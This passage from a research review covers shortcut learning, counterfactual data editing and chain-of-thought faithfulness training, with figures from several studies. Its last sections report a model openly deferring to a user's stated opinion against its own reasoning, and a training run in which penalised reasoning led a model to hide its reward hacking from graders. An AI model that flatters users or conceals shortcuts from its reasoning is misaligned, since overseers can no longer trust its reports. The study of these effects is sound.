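Without edits, the classifier is right about pictures where only the watermark is misleading, because the bird and the background together outweigh it (1.10 + 1.73 − 1.39 = 1.45). Editing the background away reduces the margin to −0.29, so the classifier now gets these pictures wrong. The watermark contributes no more than before, but the background no longer offsets it. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

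The worst margin still improves, from −2.02 to −0.29, although the prediction for that group remains wrong. Alavi proves that in this model the worst margin rises with each additional shortcut the edits cover. A developer who checks only the pictures with a misleading watermark would wrongly conclude that editing the background made the model worse.

For the classifier to be right on every group, the evidence must outweigh all the unedited shortcuts combined. Here the bird's salience is 1.10, which is less than either shortcut's vote, so both shortcuts need editing. If the bird were recognisable in 90% of the pictures, its salience would be 2.20, which is more than either vote but less than their sum of 3.12. One shortcut would then still need editing, but it could be either.

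Alavi also trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on similar pictures but 0% on the worst group. Editing all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. In groups where one shortcut pointed to the right label and another, still unedited, pointed to the wrong one, editing the helpful shortcut lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average.

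In a further experiment, the pictures had eight shortcuts and the edits covered four of them. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups where only the other four pointed to the wrong label, so the networks had learned to ignore some shortcuts without learning to ignore the others.

Several shortcuts can also make one another harder to detect. With eight shortcuts, changing one rarely reverses a prediction because the others outweigh it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, whereas measuring the change in the classifier's score found all eight. The change rate in the chest X-ray study also counts changed predictions, so a classifier could have a low rate and still give some weight to the view.

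### How many bad edits training can tolerate

Some edits damage the evidence. If a program replaces the background and accidentally turns a waterbird into a landbird, the copy still has the label "waterbird". Let δ be the share of such bad edits among those that the developer accepts. In the linear model, each one reverses the evidence, so the evidence now matches the label with probability

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

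With p = 0.9, this equals 0.9 − 0.8δ. If a shortcut that is right 80% of the time is left unedited, the evidence must be right more often than that, so δ must be below 12.5%. If no shortcut remains, the evidence only has to be better than chance, so δ only has to be below 50%. Editing more shortcuts therefore also makes training less vulnerable to bad edits.

These limits assume that the classes are equally common. When one class is more common, the classifier already favours it, and the evidence has to overcome that bias as well. Alavi first predicted tolerances of 10% and 50% for an experiment on bird photographs, but the classifier failed at lower rates. Only 21% of the photographs belonged to the rarer class, and correcting for this lowered the predictions to 3% and 21%, close to the rates where accuracy collapsed. Alavi derived the correction after seeing the failure, so the match is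 weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

The tolerance can disappear if the data contain no noise. Suppose the bird and the watermark both match the label in every unedited picture. A bad edit then produces a landbird with a waterbird's watermark and the label "waterbird", which looks exactly like a real landbird with a misleading watermark. A classifier that fits the bad edit must misclassify the real picture, and the watermark is the only remaining feature that fits every label.

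In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, one bad edit drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, when the classifier fitted that edit. A single genuine picture with a misleading watermark would prevent the evidence from losing all influence on the classifier's output. Penalising large weights also helps, because it discourages the classifier from fitting every example. The neural networks trained on cats and dogs were less sensitive to bad edits. With all the shortcuts edited, their worst-group accuracy fell gradually, from 73.3% without bad edits to 54.7% when 30% of the edits were bad.

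### Results on Waterbirds and UrbanCars

Alavi's training method, PEEL, applies each proposed type of edit and measures how much it changes the classifier's score compared with irrelevant edits, such as mirroring the picture. A person or program then checks a sample of the edits for damage. The classifier trains on those that pass, and the process repeats until no further edit has more effect than an irrelevant one. For a picture x with label y and an edited copy x′, the loss is

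loss = −log p(y | x′) + μ × KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′) )

The second term penalizes the classifier when its prediction changes after the edit. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are equal. If the classifier gives "waterbird" 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on the edited copy, KL is 0.23. The weight μ sets how much this term counts.

The second term is harmful when the edit is bad, because it penalises the classifier for responding to the change in the bird. When 10% of the edits were bad and both shortcuts were covered, worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures was 85.9% with the term and 96.9% without it.

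These pictures come from a variant of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Editing only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. As the theory predicts, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Editing both shortcuts gave 98.2%. When only the background was edited and 5% of the edits were bad, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%.

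To test the check that screens edits for damage, Alavi included an edit that pastes in a bird of the other class but keeps the label. The edit failed the check because all 50 sampled copies were bad. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the check and 85.6% without it.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy. In UrbanCars, both the background and a second object predict the type of car. Exact edits use the separate layers that the benchmark's makers combined to make each picture. In the last two rows, a program compares the classifier's mistakes with its confident successes and has language models suggest what to edit.

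| Training | Waterbirds with watermark | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 |
| Group DRO | 85.6 | 86.3 | 80.5 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 89.6 | 92.2 | 86.9 |
| Exact edits from a list | 98.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| Exact edits chosen from mistakes | 98.0 | 93.5 | 94.1 |
| Generated edits chosen from mistakes | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 |

Exact edits did better than the methods that need group labels. But ordinary photographs have no separate layers to swap, so the last row is the most realistic, and its results were much weaker. The generated edits damaged at most 0.3% of the objects. Their main fault was often leaving the shortcut in place, since only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

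Generated edits helped on Spawrious, where backgrounds predict the breed of a dog and no exact edits exist. They raised worst-group accuracy from 55.1% to 73.2% on one version of the dataset and from 34.1% to 46.5% on the other. Group DRO was better on one version (80.1%) and worse on the other (40.2%). On photographs of faces, where sex is a shortcut for blond hair, worst-group accuracy was 42.8% with generated edits and 44.8% with ordinary training. In one run the check discarded the edit that changed a person's sex, and in the other two it left no edits.

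In sentence-pair reasoning, choosing edits based on mistakes worked no better than using every kind of edit. Training on all twelve available kinds gave 64.7% on HANS, compared with 62.8% for the chosen edits and 59.0% for ordinary training.

### Hidden causes and mistaken assumptions

Anyone who keeps a label after editing a feature assumes that the feature doesn't affect the label. Training data can't confirm this because, as Alavi points out, two causal explanations can fit the same data perfectly and disagree about which feature will still predict the label elsewhere. If every waterbird in the data is on water, for example, we need outside knowledge to tell whether the label refers to the bird or the water.

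Editing a supposed shortcut sometimes changes the correct label. For example, replacing "Females" with "AI" in a sexist post made it harmless. An editor who treated words for groups as only a shortcut would keep the label "sexist" on the new version, so every such edit would produce a mislabeled example.

A real shortcut can also contain information that the evidence lacks. Using the cats and dogs alone gave an accuracy of only about 73%, while a network that also used the artificial shortcuts reached 99.2% on similar pictures. If the shortcut stays reliable wherever the classifier is used, editing it away only makes predictions worse.

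The assumed direction of cause and effect also matters. Xing and colleagues assume that effusion influences the view, because patients with severe effusion are less able to stand. On that assumption, switching the view does not change the diagnosis. But without the effusion the patient might have been standing, so a full counterfactual may change the view as well. Such an edit is a legitimate counterfactual for the patient, but training on it would preserve the link between view and diagnosis that the classifier should unlearn.

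Hidden confounding is harder to deal with because the generator can hold constant only the recorded factors. Its method assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the recorded factors and the image. Intensive care could be such a factor, since patients there are more likely to lie down, to have an effusion and to have tubes in their chest. If the generator changes the view but leaves the tubes, the classifier can still use them as a shortcut. If the generator has learned to associate AP X-rays with sicker patients, it may add fluid when it changes the view to AP, which makes the copy's label wrong.

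Xing and colleagues' results on Brazilian X-rays, which are labelled for support devices, suggest that editing the view also changes other features. A separate classifier recovered the original device label in 66.8% of X-rays after a switch of view, compared with 73% to 79% after changes of sex, age or diagnosis. The method also requires the noise pattern to contain no information about the recorded factors, but when the researchers tested this, a simple classifier could still predict the original view from the noise with an AUC of 97. They acknowledge that hidden confounding can't be ruled out from images and labels, so the copies may differ from what the patient's X-ray would have looked like.

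Alavi offers a partial safeguard, an upper limit on a classifier's error under the tested edits. Apart from allowances for sampling error, it is

error limit = ordinary error + change rate / (1 − share of bad edits)

using the type of edit with the highest value of the second term. If the ordinary error is 2%, the change rate 4% and the share of bad edits at most 20%, the limit is 7%. The change rate and the share of bad edits have to come from pictures that played no part in choosing the edits. On the Waterbirds variant, the limit was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. The guarantee also requires that the check for damage doesn't favour some kinds of picture over others, and it covers only changes that the tested edits produce one at a time. A shortcut that no edit touches can push the real error far above the limit.

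## Making the decision follow a written explanation

A language model can give reasons for its classification in words, but the label may not depend on those reasons, even when they come first. Unlike the predictor in a select-then-predict model, a language model still has the whole input when it writes the label, so it can base the label directly on the input and give plausible reasons that had no effect on it.

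Researchers have used counterfactual examples to link a classifier's decision to its written explanation. They can alter the explanation and train the classifier to change its decision to match, or alter the input and train for explanations that predict how the decision will change.

### Reversing a finding about fake audio

*VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) presents an audio language model that detects synthetic speech. Before deciding, the model writes a rationale with fixed fields that describe the recording (such as its noise level and loudness), list any time spans that contain synthetic speech, and describe the likely source. By rule, the decision is "spoof" if the rationale lists at least one synthetic span and "genuine" if it lists none.

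In ordinary training examples, the audio and the listed spans always point to the same decision, so the model can learn to decide from the audio and ignore what it has written. To separate the two, Xiao and Dang reverse the finding in 20% of the rationale examples. They replace a span with "none", or "none" with a span, and train only the decision that follows:

loss = −log P(decision that fits r̃ | audio, r̃)

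Here r̃ is the rationale with the reversed finding. The loss excludes the words of r̃, so the model isn't trained to write false findings. Across all the rationale examples, the listed spans now predict the decision every time, but the audio predicts it only 80% of the time.

The edits to reviews and photographs change the input, whereas this one changes the written finding and the target but keeps the audio the same. A recording with one synthetic word therefore still contains that word when the target becomes "genuine", which would be a labelling error in an ordinary training set. Here, the model should base the last step of its output on the written finding, and relying directly on the audio counts as the shortcut.

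To test whether the model's decision followed its rationale, the researchers edited rationales and had the model decide again. Without counterfactual training, the model still labeled 42% of recordings from one collection "spoof" after the rationale was edited to state that no segment was synthetic. With counterfactual training, the decision followed the edit on every collection.

The model had trained on edits of this form, so Xiao and Dang also tested forms absent from training. When they reversed the finding in different words, the decision followed in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.8% without counterfactual training. The decision also followed an inserted span in every case. It never changed when they contradicted the statements about noise or loudness, which shouldn't affect it.

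Writing the rationale first also improved detection of some fakes. On PartialEdit, a collection of real recordings with short synthetic edits, the model was right 99.6% of the time after writing a rationale and 78.4% when it answered directly. Both answers come from the same trained model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reversed findings.

The tests show that the decision depends on whether the rationale lists a span, but they do not establish whether it depends on where the span is. On two collections with many short fake segments, the listed spans overlapped poorly with the true ones (0.25 and 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match), yet the decision was right for 91% to 92% of recordings. An analyst could therefore get a correct decision with the wrong seconds marked as fake. The training also does not constrain how the model chooses the spans. If it lists a span because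 of background hiss, the decision will follow the rationale but still rest on the wrong evidence.

### Removing a facial movement

*VeriSpoof* trains only the step from the written finding to the decision. In *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead train a classifier to use particular evidence and then have a language model name that evidence. The classifier recognises pain or emotion from facial movements, such as lowering the brow or raising the cheeks.

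A network turns a photograph into a list z, in which each zₖ is a number between 0 and 1 for the presence of movement k. A second part computes a score for each class from z alone. The researchers also supply a graph that specifies which movements should count towards each class, and whether each supports or opposes it. To remove a movement, they set its zₖ to 0 and recalculate the score. Let D be the original score for a class minus the score after the removal. The two losses are

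sensitivity loss = average of max(0, γ − sD) over the causal movements

invariance loss = average of D² over the irrelevant movements

Here s is +1 for a movement that supports the class and −1 for one that opposes it, and γ is the margin by which the score has to shift. Suppose the margin is 1 and the score for pain is 2.0. If removing a lowered brow reduces the score to 1.4, the shift of 0.6 is 0.4 short of the margin, so the sensitivity loss for that movement is 0.4. If removing an irrelevant mouth movement reduces the score to 1.5, the invariance loss is 0.25. Training adds both losses, each with its own weight, to the usual classification loss and a loss for identifying the movements correctly.

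Pain is a useful test because a standard formula defines its intensity by six facial movements, so the researchers know which ones the classifier should use. They used 48,398 video frames of 25 people with shoulder pain and always tested the classifier on a person it had not been trained on. In the table, agreement is the overlap between the movements the classifier used and the six in the formula. Sensitivity is how often removing a causal movement shifted the score in the right direction, and invariance is how often removing an irrelevant movement left the score almost unchanged.

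| Training | Agreement | Sensitivity | Invariance | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Both, invariance weight 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Both, invariance weight 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Both, invariance weight 8 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

No experiment drops only one of the losses, but varying the weight suggests what each contributes. With a low invariance weight, the classifier was more sensitive to both the right movements and irrelevant ones than it was with neither loss. The sensitivity loss seems to make the score react more to everything, while the invariance loss seems to restrict that reaction to the movements in the graph. At the highest weight, the two losses together lowered AUC by about three and a half points.

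The losses make the classifier follow whatever graph the researchers supply, even a wrong one. In a second experiment, on seven emotion classes, Huynh and colleagues scrambled the graph so that it matched movements to the wrong emotions. The classifier's agreement was 0.71 with the scrambled graph and 0.44 with the real one. With a graph learned from noisy automatic labels, adding the two losses raised agreement with that graph from 0.50 to 0.84, but the share of movements used by the classifier that were actually present in the face fell from 27% to 24%. With a graph based on expert descriptions of each emotion, that share was 59% with the losses and 50% without them, so most of the improvement over the noisy graph came from the better graph.

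The researchers then added a small language model to write the explanation. When they trained it only to name the movements that were present, removing a movement from z removed it from the text only 6% of the time. The text sounded right because certain movements usually go with certain emotions. Instead of training the model more, they added a rule that suppresses the word for movement k more strongly the further zₖ falls below 0.5. With this rule, removing a causal movement removed it from the text 62% of the time, and removing an irrelevant one left the causal movements in the text 64% of the time.

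A language model that received the movements as text, with no special training, was about as consistent. When the researchers deleted a movement from its input, its prediction responded as the graph required in 57% of causal cases and 72% of irrelevant ones. The comparison is rough because the two systems were tested slightly differently. The written explanation also has no influence on the specially trained system's decision. The class score comes from z, and the program copies the resulting emotion into the text, which is why the text and the decision agree.

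### Reasoning that lets another model predict the answer

Most language models write a chain of thought, or free-form reasoning, before the answer and have no list like z to intervene on. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) test whether this reasoning helps a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer to an altered input.

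In the main experiments, the original question contains a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The altered question is the same question without the cue. The simulator receives both questions, along with the reasoning and answer for the original, and predicts the answer to the altered one.

| Answer with cue | Answer without cue | Reasoning | Simulator's likely prediction |
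|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | Argues for B and omits the cue | B (wrong) |
| B | A | Favours A but defers to the professor | A (right) |
| B | B | Favours A but defers to the professor | A (wrong) |
| B | B | Argues for B and omits the cue | B (right) |

A model therefore has to mention the cue's influence when the cue changed its answer and not otherwise, so it can't succeed by always mentioning the cue.

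Training runs in rounds:

1. The model answers both versions of each question, and the simulator makes its prediction.
2. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
3. The model trains on the successful reasoning as a positive example and on the unsuccessful reasoning as a negative one.

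For a question x, with r⁺ and y⁺ as the successful reasoning and its answer, and r⁻ and y⁻ as the unsuccessful ones, the loss is

loss = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

The weight R is 5 if the reasoning changed whether the simulator was right, compared with a simulator that receives the answer without the reasoning.

Hase and Potts report a gain of 35 accuracy points in detecting reliance on planted cues, where "accuracy" means the square root of recall times specificity. Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it leaves unflagged. This measure is better than plain accuracy because the cues kept for testing changed one model's answers only 16% of the time. A simulator that never reported influence would therefore have a plain accuracy of 84%, but it would score zero on this measure.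 On sentence pairs from SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with less than 3% false alarms.

Asking for faithful reasoning was much less effective than training. The best of four prompts, which described the whole test, raised the score of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning alone, where the model samples several chains of thought and trains on the successful and unsuccessful ones. With rewriting, the score reached 78% in two hours, whereas reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. On cues absent from training, the score reached 81% with rewriting and about 67% without it.

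The gains were much smaller, about 2 points of accuracy, for general counterfactuals, where a language model altered the question itself, for example by replacing "most" with "least". On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable and not from its reasoning, because a simulator that received only the answers improved as well. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, there was no gain.

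Hase and Potts suggest that the difference arises because a cue in the question indicates what the model may need to report. They also put the cue only in the altered question, so that the reasoning had to describe in advance how a cue would affect the answer. The model had no way to determine which of several cues to discuss, and discussing one did not help the simulator when the test used another. General counterfactuals are also hard to anticipate.

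Training raised the score only from 53% to 57% for cues against an answer, such as a fake comment marking an option as incorrect, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. The models learned the training examples perfectly but didn't generalise. Training on planted cues also didn't transfer to general counterfactuals. Hase and Potts note that their cues are somewhat artificial and don't correspond to a specific danger, so the results don't show how well the method would expose a shortcut that nobody planted.

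### Transfer between explanation styles

If faithfulness improves only for the kind of explanation a model trained on, developers would have to repeat the training for every new format. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested three formats, which they call styles. For the text "I hate waking up early" and the prediction "negative", they are:

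- **Attribution:** name the most important word, "hate".
- **Redaction:** copy the text with that word blanked out.
- **Counterfactual:** rewrite the text to reverse the prediction, as in "I love waking up early".

To make training examples, the researchers blanked out each word in turn and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. They used the word with the largest effect to write an explanation in each style. An explanation counts as faithful if the prediction changes when someone edits the text accordingly. On posts labelled by sentiment, only 30% to 44% of the training explanations were faithful, though this was still a higher share than for the models' own explanations.

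Training two older models, Tulu-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, raised faithfulness in 15 of 18 comparisons. For the larger model on sentiment, faithfulness rose from 14% to 26% for attribution, from 11% to 20% for redaction and from 30% to 60% for counterfactuals. Training in one explanation style also improved the others. For example, a model trained only to name important words became better at rewriting a text to reverse its own prediction.

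Transfer to new tasks was less reliable. A model trained on attribution for sentiment became 7 points more faithful on sentence pairs and 4 points more on news topics. Models trained on redaction or counterfactuals usually didn't improve on new tasks. Attribution was also the only style whose gains from one-word training held consistently for explanations of two to five words.

Training does transfer between styles, but the three styles are similar. They all depend on finding the same influential word and are judged by the same test. Doi and colleagues left out chains of thought because it is hard to construct faithful examples when each step has to influence the next.

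Some of the gains may also have come from the model becoming less certain of its predictions, since less certain predictions are easier to reverse and so more explanations pass the test. After training on attribution, the larger model's accuracy fell from 81% to 65% on sentence pairs and from 82% to 60% on news topics. This explanation fits the sentiment results less well, because accuracy there rose from 71% to 79%.

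### Reporting a shortcut and keeping it

Relying on the right evidence and truthfully reporting what one relied on are separate goals. In one of Hase and Potts' examples, a user asks whether eating a husband's last doughnut was morally unacceptable, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model answered "no" without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it called the act inconsiderate and favoured "yes" in its reasoning, but then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered "no".

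The explanation had become more faithful, but the model still relied on the user's opinion. Hase and Potts intended this, because their method does not specify which evidence a model should use.

The two goals can even conflict. The simulator usually predicts correctly from the answer alone unless the cue has changed that answer, so it is mainly in those cases that the reasoning can determine whether the prediction is right. Giving extra weight to such reasoning therefore also rewards the model for being influenced by the cue. Hase and Potts chose the weight of 5 because it kept the cues' influence roughly constant. Higher weights could increase that influence, while lower ones could reduce it and still make it easier to detect.

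In *VeriSpoof*, balancing the training data weakened a shortcut, but also training the model to name the audio processing in its answer added no consistent benefit. An early version of the model treated properties of the recording channel as evidence, and when a filter removed low frequencies, 12% to 27% of fakes passed as genuine. Xiao and Dang applied the same filters, silences and volume changes to both real and fake training recordings, which reduced the rate to between 2% and 7%. With the naming added, it was between 2% and 9%.

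A truthful report still helps a developer find the shortcut and edit the training data. This works only if the reports stay truthful while other training continues.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives a warning from one of Google's own training runs, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program pass its tests even though it doesn't work properly.

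A model can reduce a penalty of this kind by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning. Suppose a grader detects 90% of shortcuts when the reasoning describes them, but only 30% when it has to rely on the finished work alone. Leaving out the description then cuts the expected penalty by two thirds, and the model keeps any reward from the shortcut.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of terms related to hacking, fell by 61% during the run. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of the finished work associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, so the drop in discussion didn't mean that the model had stopped taking them. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%,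 the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop, though Google describes the penalised run as small and not part of any production model. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

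Counterfactual Simulation Training also shapes the model's written reasoning, but it rewards the model for disclosing an influence when altering the question confirms it. Penalizing every mention of a shortcut discourages that disclosure. However, the model gets no reward for mentioning a shortcut that none of the researchers' tested alterations change.
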